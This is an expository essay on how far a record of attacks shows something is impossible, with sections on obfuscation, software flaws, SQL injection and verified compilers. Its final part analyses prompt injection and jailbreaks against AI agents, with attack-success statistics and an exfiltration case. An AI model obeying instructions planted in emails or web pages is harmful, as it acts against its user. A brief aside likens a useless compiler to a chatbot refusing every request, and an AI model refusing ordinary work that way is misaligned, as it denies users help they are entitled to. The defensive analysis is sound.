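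In October 2015 Jean-Sébastien Coron published a very fast attack on GGH15, the newest family of multilinear maps. In the mailing-list discussion *end of the last multilinear map?* (2015), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked, "Are all multilinear-map proposals broken now?" Chris Peikert replied that it depended on which problem had to be hard. He said that all the direct methods for letting several people agree on a key had failed, because they publish encodings of zero that attackers can use. Many obfuscators remained unbroken because they don't publish such encodings, at least not directly. He added that whether the attacks could be extended to obfuscators was a very important question.

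Four months later, Bernstein reported the first efficient attack on obfuscators that used GGH13, by Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry. They ran an obfuscated program on inputs for which it returns zero and put the leftover numbers from the zero tests into a specially chosen polynomial. The result showed which of two equivalent programs the obfuscated one came from, which iO is meant to hide.

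That attack didn't seem to work on CLT13, so Coron, Lee and colleagues extended the older method in *Zeroizing Attacks on Indistinguishability Obfuscation over CLT13*. They rewrote each result of the zero test as a product of three factors, each depending on a different part of the input. Varying the parts separately gave them two matrices, and dividing one by the other revealed the secret primes. This broke almost every CLT13 obfuscator that reads one input bit per step.

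Attackers kept finding new attacks as designers proposed repairs. Hhan, Kim and Cho kept a list of the results, shown here as of April 2020.

| Family | Source of the encodings | Obfuscators that use it |
|---|---|---|
| GGH13 | Lattices with extra algebraic structure | Attacks on all of them, though some need a quantum computer or work only for certain settings |
| CLT13 | Whole numbers modulo a product of secret primes | Attacks on many of them for certain types of program; no known attack on several others |
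| GGH15 | Lattices | Attacks on three; no known attack on two |

Attackers had therefore broken all three families of maps for key agreement, but not every obfuscator. Hhan and colleagues also note that an attack on certain types of program doesn't always defeat the obfuscator, because some ways of converting a program into matrices avoid the vulnerable types.

The obfuscators that remained unbroken were still hard to trust. Jain and colleagues write that most constructions had no simple assumption behind them, or had one invented for the purpose, and that the cycles of attacks and fixes lowered confidence further. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), an article by a co-founder of an encryption company, argues that confidence should come from surviving rigorous scrutiny rather than from an absence of attacks. By that standard, a repair that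 nobody had yet attacked deserved little confidence.

### The 2020 construction

Multilinear maps kept failing, so researchers looked for ways to obfuscate programs that required less of them. They reduced the number of hidden values the map must multiply together to three, but the only candidate maps that could multiply three came from the same vulnerable families. Multiplying two is much easier. Certain elliptic curves provide maps that do this, called bilinear maps, which cryptographers had long used for other purposes. Their zero test is exact and leaves no small number for a zeroizing attack to use.

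To build obfuscation using only bilinear maps, researchers also needed new kinds of pseudorandom generator, and attackers broke some early proposals. Jain and colleagues write that exploring the limits of those attacks helped them find simpler assumptions that resisted every known attack, though the assumptions were still new.

The last step was to replace the new assumptions with old ones. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that iO is possible if four well-studied problems are hard enough. They later removed learning with errors from the list, which left three assumptions:

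- Bilinear maps hide the numbers they encode, in a precise sense that cryptographers had used since 2004.
- A local pseudorandom generator exists. It stretches a random seed into a longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. The attacker has to find secret numbers from linear equations, a small share of which are wrong. In learning with errors, by contrast, every equation is slightly off.

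The LPN assumption makes it possible to run the generator with a bilinear map, which can multiply only two hidden numbers together. If each output bit depends on five seed bits, computing it directly may require multiplying five. The construction instead masks the seed with LPN equations and publishes the masked version. A hidden calculation then removes the mask but leaves the LPN errors in. If 1% of the seed's entries are wrong, an output that depends on five of them is right with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Few outputs are wrong, so the corrections take up little space. The obfuscator prepares certain products of the secret numbers in advance, so that unmasking the seed and correcting the outputs never requires multiplying more than two hidden numbers.

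Anyone who breaks the obfuscator efficiently must also refute one of the three assumptions, all of which researchers had studied for reasons unrelated to iO. Research on the mathematics behind LPN, for example, goes back to the 1950s. With 10,000 secret numbers and 1% of the equations wrong, every attack Jain and colleagues knew of would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants.

### Its limits and what has happened since

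The construction is far too slow to use. Buterin estimates that the running time of such schemes grows faster than λ¹⁰, where λ is the security parameter and breaking the scheme should take about 2^λ steps. For λ = 100, that is more than 10²⁰ steps. He puts the actual running time at longer than the lifetime of the universe in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026). A newer method called Diamond iO is much faster, but it depends on less-tested assumptions and is still infeasible.

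The security proof also depends on its assumptions, and in 2026 AI systems produced results that tested some of them. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis bears on the local generator, because finding the seed is the kind of logic problem that OpenAI's algorithm solves. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives a running time whose exponent is about n × log log n/√(log n), for n variables. The construction needs only that attacks take more than about 2^(n^ε) steps for some ε above zero, however small. The new algorithm's time bound exceeds even 2^(n^0.99) for large n, so it doesn't refute the assumption.

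LPN also appears to be intact. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) still call it a foundational assumption. They say it is an open question whether random cases of LPN are as hard as the hardest ones, the kind of guarantee Regev proved for learning with errors.

There is more doubt about bilinear maps. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the weaknesses AI companies recently found in existing cryptography may affect elliptic curves, though US officials didn't name the systems. If the weaknesses extend to the curves used for bilinear maps, the construction could lose its proof of security.

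A large quantum computer would break the bilinear maps, and therefore the construction. Researchers have therefore tried to build iO from lattices alone. Learning with errors can hide the program, but the user has to see its outputs, so these obfuscators also publish a hint that reveals them. Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, list four assumptions that such hints are safe. A direct attack had broken one, and the other three had counterexamples, meaning particular versions that an attacker can break. Hsieh and colleagues proposed a fifth, with hints that look random on their own, to avoid the weaknesses they had found.

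Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (December 2025) wrote that all the lattice-based candidates rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of them known to be broken. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) reports that still no known construction both resists quantum computers and rests on well-founded assumptions. We have much the same kind of evidence about quantum-resistant iO today as we had about iO in 2016, and we should be just as slow to call it impossible.

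### Three inferences from the failures

People could first infer that attackers would break the next practical obfuscator, and so far that has been correct. Programmers have shuffled the logic of their programs for decades, often to stop people modifying games, and attackers regularly undo it. Cryptographers' obfuscators did no better in practice. In 2014 researchers released a 25-gigabyte program that hid one secret input, and Bernstein's group broke it in 19 minutes with 21 PCs. In 2021 attackers broke all 97 entries in a contest for practical methods before the contest ended.

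Those 97 entries competed in one contest, so they count as far fewer than 97 independent trials. But the earlier failures support the same conclusion, and the 2020 construction isn't a counterexample because nobody can run it. The strongest reason to doubt the conclusion is the history of hash functions, which became dependable after decades of attacks without any proof like Jain and colleagues'. The designers of local mixing, a method that keeps replacing small parts of a program with equivalent ones, hope to repeat that history within a few years with AI's help. Buterin calls the method "a wild and risky bet" in *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026).

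Barak and colleagues proved the second inference, that no general method can achieve the strong goal, twelve years before the first iO candidate appeared, so it doesn't depend on the record of failures. The 2020 construction doesn't contradict it.

The third inference, that iO is impossible too, is wrong if Jain and colleagues' three assumptions hold. Anyone who proved it would also have proved that P ≠ NP, solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If P = NP, an obfuscator could efficiently replace each program with a standard version, such as the alphabetically first program of the same size that gives the same outputs. Equivalent programs of the same size would then become identical, so nobody could tell which one had been obfuscated, as iO requires.

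In 2016, the only grounds for pessimism about indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) were the failures of earlier candidates, and these were weaker evidence than their number suggested. More than a dozen obfuscators depended on just three families of multilinear maps, and zeroizing attacks worked on all three. The attacks were good evidence against the next obfuscator built on such maps, but poor evidence about iO built without them.

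## Memory errors, injection flaws and compiler bugs in software

Ordinary software has much more varied authors and methods than the early obfuscators did, but people who search large programs for flaws still usually find some. Many engineers have concluded that all large programs have flaws an attacker can exploit.

### The early record

Multics was an operating system, the software that manages a computer and the programs on it. Its designers had made security a main goal since 1965, so it was a demanding test. In 1974 the US Air Force published the results of an attempt to break into it. Karger and Schell, who had worked on the project, look back on it in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). Multics was then the most secure operating system on the market, and its manufacturer, Honeywell, had rejected a proposal to improve it because it considered Multics secure enough. The team still found significant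 vulnerabilities. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, describes a successful break-in to another large system.

Accounts like these probably exaggerate how often attackers succeeded, because a team that failed to get in would have had less to publish. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) gives better figures for ordinary programs, because it lists every program tested. The study began when noise on a phone line during a storm added random characters to what one of the researchers was typing and crashed the programs he was using. The researchers then deliberately fed random characters to 88 utilities, such as editors, compilers and mail programs, on several versions of Unix.

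| System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC VAX | 85 | 25 | 29.4% |
| Sun | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| HP | 75 | 25 | 33.3% |
| SCO Xenix | 55 | 16 | 29.1% |
| IBM AIX | 49 | 12 | 24.5% |
| Sequent | 73 | 19 | 26.0% |

Most of these systems descend from the same Berkeley version of Unix, so they are not six independent trials. A crash isn't always a security flaw, but one of the bugs came from the same programming practice that the Internet worm of 1988 exploited. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the study in 1995 and reported in *Fuzz Revisited* that the systems they could compare had become noticeably more reliable but still failed at significant rates. They could not crash any of the network services they tested.

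A short calculation shows why the pessimists are usually right about large programs. Suppose programmers leave an average of d flaws per line, and the flaws are independent. A program of N lines then has no flaws with probability

e^(−dN)

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives a historical density of about 1,000 memory errors per million lines of C and C++ code in Android, Google's phone operating system. At that density, a program of 1,000 lines has a 37% chance of containing no memory errors, and a program of 10,000 lines has a chance of about one in 22,000. Sizeable software is therefore almost certain to contain memory errors as long as the density stays at its usual level, but a record of failures can't show that it has to stay there.

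### Memory errors

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as 16 bytes for a name. When one function calls another, the computer stores a return address, the place in the code to go back to afterwards. On most processors, this address comes after the called function's buffers in memory. In C, the main language of Unix, a program can copy text into a buffer without checking that it fits.

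Suppose the return address comes right after a 16-byte buffer and an attacker sends 24 bytes. The first 16 fill the buffer and the last eight replace the return address. When the function finishes, the computer uses those eight bytes of input data as the address to jump to, which can be the start of the attacker's own instructions inside the buffer.

Buffer overflows depended on the choice of language and hardware from the start. Karger and Schell write that the published history of security problems in the Multics operating system contains essentially no buffer overflows. Its programmers used PL/I, a language that requires a maximum length for every string and cuts off text that is too long. The hardware prevented data from being run as instructions. The stack also grew upward in memory, so an overflow ran into unused space instead of the return address. The Air Force team still broke into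 Multics through other flaws.

C and its successor C++ became far more popular than PL/I, and engineers spent decades adding protections to them one at a time. Each protection blocks some ways of exploiting memory errors, but programmers still make the errors. Many processors now prevent data from being run as instructions, but an attacker can point the return address at useful code already in the program. Guard pages, which are inaccessible stretches of memory, catch an overflow only if it reaches one. Vander Stoep notes that attackers can chain several memory errors to get past defences, including those designed specifically for such errors.

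Memory-safe languages prevent the error itself. A Java or Rust program checks that a position is within an array before writing there. An attempt to write past the end stops the program but doesn't give the attacker control. Rust's compiler also rejects a program unless it can confirm that the program never uses memory after releasing it. Rust programmers can bypass some of these checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

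Google has tested this on a large scale by writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code in place. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) calls the effect counterintuitive because the total risk fell quickly even though the old code remained. Developers keep finding and fixing flaws in old code, so the total falls if new code adds few. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022 by Google's count (ThreatDown), and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, then below 20% for the first time in 2025.

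By then Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. One case is little evidence, but finding so few would be unlikely if the true density were above about 1.1 per million lines, which is still some 900 times lower than for C and C++. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. This probably makes Rust look somewhat safer than it is, but is unlikely to do so by a factor of hundreds.

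The one flaw was a buffer overflow in the unsafe code of a library that reads images. Google fixed it before release, and Android's guard pages would have stopped anyone from exploiting it. About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory errors. Vander Stoep suggests several reasons the lines are safer than that, including that "unsafe" leaves most of Rust's checks on and that reviewers look harder at those blocks.

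More than 80% of the vulnerabilities in Android in 2025 were not memory errors. A memory-safe language can't detect, for example, a missing check on whether a user has permission to read a file.

### SQL injection

Websites often store their data in a database and send it queries in a language called SQL. A careless program builds a query by pasting in whatever the user typed:

`"SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"`

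If the user types `Ann`, the database looks up Ann's account. An attacker can instead type `x' OR '1'='1`, which turns the query into

`SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE owner = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every account.

Programmers could try to filter out suspicious input, but that works badly. A filter that bans quotation marks locks out Mr O'Brien, and it misses attacks on queries that contain numbers, where an attacker can type `5 OR 1=1` without any quotation marks. The reliable remedy is a parameterised query:

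`SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?`

The database works out the structure of this query first, with the question mark standing for a value. The program then sends the name separately. If someone types the attack above, the database searches for an owner with that exact text as a name and finds no match.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) conclude that "detection lost and structure won". They see buffer overflows, SQL injection and prompt injection as the same confusion of data with commands, though natural language has no grammar to separate the two.

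Parameterising a query prevents injection only in that query, so if a program has 1,000 queries and 995 are parameterised, an attacker still has five to try. Some parts of a query, such as the name of the column to sort by, usually can't be parameters, so programmers go back to pasting text into the query. Someone who examined many websites could therefore keep finding SQL injection decades after engineers learned how to prevent it. Those findings would be good evidence that the next carelessly written website may have the same flaw, but no evidence that databases are inherently vulnerable.

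### Bugs in every compiler

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions a processor can run. A mistake in the compiler can make a correct program behave incorrectly, and the programmer may look for the error in their own code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-year search for such mistakes using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If one compiler's translation gave a different result from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

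They reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, the version of the GCC compiler in one release of Ubuntu Linux made a program treat 1 as greater than 255. Each commercial compiler produced both kinds of error within a few hours of testing.

These failures were more independent than those of language models, which often share wrong answers. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result. They suggest this is because most of the bugs are in the stages that rearrange a program to make it faster, and each compiler represents programs differently in those stages. Their method would have missed an error that all the compilers shared. But since there is so little sign of copied mistakes, the most likely common cause of the failures is that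 people wrote all these compilers in the usual way, by hand and with tests.

Testing reduces the number of bugs. On a million random programs generated by Csmith, the LLVM compiler produced wrong results for about 0.2% in version 1.9, 7.5% in one later version, and 0.0002% in version 2.8. Part of the improvement came from fixing bugs that Csmith had found, so other tests might show a smaller improvement.

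### The compiler with a proof

Of the 11 compilers, only CompCert has a mathematical proof that most of its stages are correct. Xavier Leroy led its development, and a program called Coq checks every step of the proof. The theorem in Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* is roughly that if CompCert produces a translation, and the original program never does anything that C leaves undefined, then the translation behaves as the original program should. Leroy points out that a compiler that always reports an error would also satisfy this theorem. Such a compiler would be safe but useless, like the chatbot that refuses every request, so people still have to test whether CompCert can translate the programs they care about.

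The early version of CompCert translated a program in 14 stages, and Leroy proved each stage separately. If each stage preserves a program's behaviour, so does the whole chain. He used a shortcut for some stages, such as the one that assigns the program's values to registers, the processor's few fast storage slots. Two values that the program needs at the same time must not share a register. Good methods for finding an assignment are complicated and hard to prove correct, but checking an assignment is easy. CompCert therefore uses unproved code to find one and a small, proved checker to confirm it, and stops if the check fails.

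A checker can guarantee that every compiled program it accepts behaves the same way as its source, even though no program can decide this for every pair of programs. The checker rejects whatever it cannot confirm, as Rust's compiler does, so it also rejects some correct programs.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert. In one case, it compared −1 with a number that had to be 0 or 1 and treated −1 as the larger. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved code that first reads a C program, and Leroy later extended the proof to cover much of that code. In two other cases, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor didn't include the limit. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction.

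Csmith found none of the middle-stage errors in this compiler that it had found in every other one. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, it could not find any wrong results from the newest version. This probably does not mean that the search was weak, as it might with image classifiers, because the same search had succeeded against every other compiler. The proof explains why it failed against this one.

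*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews CompCert's known bugs and finds none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unproved code writes out the processor's instructions, and more systematic testing could have caught them. The proof itself relies on Coq, the software that checks it, which has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé nevertheless consider it very unlikely that someone would prove a false theorem about CompCert by accident without noticing.

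### What verification costs

Leroy's CompCert compiler and its proof took about three years of one person's work and 42,000 lines of Coq, three-quarters of them for the proof. By 2011 the total was 50,000 lines and four years, according to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011). On a small set of test programs, code compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower than code compiled with GCC at its second level of optimisation.

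Part of an operating system has been verified too. In 1974 Karger and Schell's team concluded that "restructuring is essential" for Multics, around a small core that people could verify. The Air Force stopped work on that core in 1976. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, a small core, or kernel, that isolates the other programs on a computer from each other. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes about 10,000 lines of code with 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. The proofs show that the C code meets its specification and that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what. A further proof shows that the final machine instructions match the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

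Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, says building and verifying it took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and thinks a second attempt would take less than ten. Excluding the one-off investment in tools, the cost was under $400 per line of code. microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the same project, puts the cost of a comparable unverified kernel at a half to a third of that.

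At $400 per line, verifying 10,000 lines of code is affordable, but verifying the 5 million lines of Rust in Android would cost $2 billion. The actual cost might be higher, because more parts can affect each other in a larger program.

### From verified parts to whole systems

The claim that all sizeable software has exploitable flaws has held up well for software written in the usual way. It is wrong about particular classes of flaw, since a program in a memory-safe language with no unsafe code has no buffer overflows unless the language's own tools or libraries contain a mistake. The claim is still plausible for whole systems, because attackers can exploit anything the proofs and the language don't cover.

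A specification can be wrong. In one version of CompCert for the KVX processor, reading from an invalid address always gave zero in the formal model. The model classed every address outside the program's own blocks of memory as invalid, but the real processor allows access to nearby addresses and returns whatever is stored there. The proof still succeeded because it was about the model, not the real processor. Monniaux and Boulmé report that the developers corrected this, and recommend testing CompCert's formal models against real machines. Regehr, one of Yang's co-authors, also thinks that confidence in CompCert depends on checking its descriptions of C and of the processor.

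The proofs about seL4 likewise assume that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written instructions are correct. They also don't cover the programs that run on top of the kernel, so a verified kernel will still run banking software that sends money to anyone who requests it.

Attackers can also tamper with software before it reaches the user. During the Multics evaluation, the Air Force team secretly added a trap door, a hidden way in, to the copy at MIT that Honeywell used for development. Honeywell unknowingly shipped the trap door to the Pentagon, and nobody found it until about a year after the team's report came out. The trap door was harmless without a further change. A memory-safe language would not have kept it out, and a proof would have helped only if Honeywell had checked that it was shipping the version proved correct.

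AI systems like the two that broke into AISI's simulated company network are making it take much less effort to search for flaws. The Android figures date from 2025 and Monniaux and Boulmé's review from 2022, so neither reflects a search by systems this capable. If the arguments for memory safety and proof are right, these systems will find flaws mainly in unsafe blocks, incorrect specifications and the unproved first and last stages of compilers. A wrong translation from one of CompCert's proved stages would weaken those arguments much more than another hundred bugs in ordinary compilers.

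AI could also make proofs take much less work than they did for Leroy or the seL4 team, as the quick formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests. But that theorem takes one line to state, and everyone agrees on what it means. To verify a phone, someone would first have to write down everything it should and shouldn't do, and a computer can't check whether that description matches what its users wanted.

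## Prompt injection and safeguard failures in language models

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise an email from a florist. The email ends, "Please reply to confirm that Friday is fine." The request is meant for the user, so a good summary would mention it. But an assistant that can send email might mistake the request for an instruction to itself and reply to confirm Friday, although the user never asked it to and may be away that day.

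Text that causes this mistake is called a prompt injection. The florist meant no harm, but an attacker can plant such a sentence in an email or web page. The risk is greatest with agents, language models that can use tools such as an email account or a web browser. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, analyses eleven real attacks. In one, text in an untrusted document or website made ChatGPT's Mac app keep sending the user's conversations to a server the attacker controlled.

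Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, but nobody has found an equivalent for ordinary language. Attackers have kept succeeding against new models and new defences. It is still undecided whether the weakness is intrinsic to language models.

### What the tests have found

Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences in 2025. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

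Developers now publish their own figures, some from tests by the security company Gray Swan. The Claude results in this table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The GPT results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds at least once |
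|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |

Gray Swan used an older set of attacks for Opus 4.5, and the sets for the later Claude and GPT models may also differ. It is therefore safest to compare each model with its predecessor. In both pairs, the attacks' success rate fell by about two-thirds.

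These tests probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Gray Swan collected the attacks used to test GPT-6 Astra from competitions held by April 2026, months before the model's release, so their designers almost certainly wrote them for other models. Tests with fixed attacks like these had also made the twelve defences look strong before they were broken.

OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%, which is about an 18-fold drop in failures. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 of them for an even chance of success, up from 18. But OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and tested it against the same line of attackers, so Gray Swan's figure is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

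A score of zero can also be misleading. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model, includes a test in which the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts when extended thinking was on, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks through a graphical interface had a 78.6% success rate after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with added safeguards, but a 0% success rate in a coding test. The higher rate in the graphical interface test may be due more to stronger attacks than to a weaker model.

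All the 200-attempt rates for computer use are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. With no failures in 14 independent scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which is stronger evidence because the same calculation gives an upper limit of 2.3%. But that limit applies only to the attacks in the test, and better attacks could succeed more often.

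### Why repeated attempts are not independent

A single attempt on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%, so the attempts are correlated, and an attacker who has failed many times is less likely than average to succeed on the next try.

The simplest explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If no attack in the collection works on 37% of them, and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 4.7% with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. These figures almost exactly match the results. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios could also fit three numbers, but some such mixture is likely.

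If so, the average hides a large difference between users. Someone whose agent works in one of the vulnerable scenarios faces an attacker who almost always succeeds within a hundred attempts, while other users may be fairly safe. Narisetty and colleagues write that a defence like this fails with a probability that climbs towards certainty under repetition, but the figures could equally level off near 63%. (They also attribute the figures to a coding test for which Anthropic's card gives much lower rates, such as 10.0% after 200 attempts with extended thinking.)

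The correlation doesn't protect against an attacker who learns from failures, because such an attacker isn't limited to a fixed collection of attacks. Anthropic expects determined attackers with enough time to do better than its tests suggest.

Extra safeguards around the model can help. In another of Anthropic's tests, improved safeguards in its browser extension cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

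### Jailbreaks need a different remedy

The record for jailbreaks is similar. AISI's experts jailbroke every system they tested, but for some models the time they needed rose from minutes to hours. This is better evidence of progress than a falling score on a fixed set of attacks, because the experts could adapt to each model. FAR.AI's result of July 2026, in which two of four leading models withstood its attacks, is also evidence of progress. But persistence still helps attackers a lot. Promptfoo, which tests AI systems, found that its success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when it could spread an attack over several messages, according to VentureBeat.

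Reliably separating instructions from data, such as a user's request from the contents of an email, could completely solve prompt injection but would not help against jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the harmful request comes from the person entitled to give instructions. The model, or a filter around it, has to judge whether the request itself is acceptable.

### The argument from shared representation

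Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that prompt injection follows from how language models are built. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same embeddings for the developer's instructions and the emails it reads, so the word "reply" starts out as the same numbers in both. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of developers' instructions also appeared in users' messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

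Each layer of the model then changes these numbers to reflect the surrounding text, and the result is the token's representation. Pant and colleagues ask how well anyone could tell, from a representation alone, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = (1 − TV)/2

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of representations for trusted and untrusted text. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible representations, between the probability that trusted text falls in the set and the probability that untrusted text does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

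Suppose, for example, that a representation can take only three values.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted text | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Untrusted text | 10% | 20% | 70% |

With a short list like this, TV is half the sum of the differences, or (0.6 + 0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. The lowest possible error rate is (1 − 0.6)/2, or 20%. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for C, and to toss a coin for B. For either kind of text, this is wrong in the 10% of cases that look like the other kind and in half of the 20% that fall on B, for a total of 20%.

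The formula is a standard result in statistics. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text always has some influence on what a useful model does, since the model has to read it, and that training can cover only a finite number of the ways to word a request. They conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that rewording will never affect a decision, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool.

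### Gaps in the proof

The formula shows that errors are unavoidable only if trusted and untrusted text overlap at the point where the model decides what to do. The initial embeddings overlap, but this matters little because the model can also use a word's position and the markers around it. Similarly, a person who saw only the word "reply" couldn't say who wrote it, but could easily tell after seeing where it stood on the page.

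Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for the later layers, where the model has had a chance to use those clues. They argue that without the overlap, a model couldn't process users' text in the same space as its instructions. But a representation contains thousands of numbers, so one of them could encode the text's source while the others encode its meaning.

Their measurements don't settle the matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, they measured the distance between developers' instructions and users' messages at five layers. It rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer. This measure isn't total variation (TV), and it can be small even when two distributions don't overlap at all. The instructions and messages also differ in subject and style, and most messages to a chatbot are instructions too. A better test would put the same sentences in both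 the developer's instructions and the user's message.

The proof has a more serious gap near its end. Pant and colleagues correctly show that good behaviour on a finite set of examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on other wordings, but it doesn't follow, as they conclude, that the model will actually fail on one of them. A child who has practised twenty sums may go on to add every other pair of numbers correctly, though the twenty sums don't guarantee it. The argument supports only the claim that training examples alone can't provide a guarantee. That limit applies to anything that learns from examples, whatever its architecture, and other methods can sometimes provide a guarantee, as certified defences for image classifiers do.

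Pant and colleagues prove that a model can't guarantee that two untrusted texts with the same meaning will have exactly the same effect on its decisions. This guarantee isn't quite security against prompt injection either. An assistant that obeyed the florist's request in every wording would meet the requirement, although an attacker could control it easily. An assistant whose chance of refusing fell from 99.99% to 99.98% after a trivial rewording would violate it but could still be quite safe. In Pant and colleagues' experiment, two small models refused the harmful request in all five attacks. The length and wording of the replies changed, but Pant and colleagues accept that this doesn't violate their definition in its strict form.

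### Not perfect and not good enough

Even a sound version of the theorem would show only that some errors are unavoidable. The lowest possible error rate is 1% if TV is 0.98 and one in 10,000 if TV is 0.9998. The latter rate may be fine for an assistant that only writes summaries, but not for one that makes payments and reads millions of messages.

The error rate can also be much higher for single words than for whole sentences. Suppose a model misjudges the source of each word independently 20% of the time. A majority vote over each 25-word sentence would be wrong only about once in 2,700 sentences. But an attacker would choose words that look trusted, so the errors would not be independent.

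A forecaster would therefore need to know how small an attacker can make TV for a whole message. Pant and colleagues apply their formula to this case but do not calculate this minimum. They expect it to fall as the attacker's budget grows but acknowledge that they haven't proved this.

### Designs that the theorem excludes

The theorem applies only under certain conditions, and developers can build systems that don't meet some of them. It does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, block untrusted text from influencing certain decisions, or label each token's source in a way that outside text cannot alter. It also does not cover systems in which a separate program decides which actions to allow.

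Pant and colleagues mention one design of the labelled kind, ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings starting at the first layer. The model can otherwise remain a transformer, so even if the proof worked, it would establish a weakness only in transformers without such protections.

A model outside the theorem's scope isn't necessarily secure, because it could correctly identify a sentence as coming from an email and still follow it. Labels make it possible to train a model to treat text from different sources differently, but someone still has to test whether the training worked.

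The best evidence for Pant and colleagues' view is an experiment they cite, in which Zverev and colleagues measured how well models separate instructions from data. No model did well, and neither better prompts nor further training closed much of the gap. But this failure was universal only among models of the time, and the recent fall in attack rates suggests that training can do more than it did then.

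### Permissions outside the model

Developers can also assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit what it can do when that happens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. A separate program checks each action against a policy before it takes effect. If the user asked only for a summary of the florist's email, the policy could let the assistant read that email and do nothing else. The program would then block any reply, whatever made the model attempt one.

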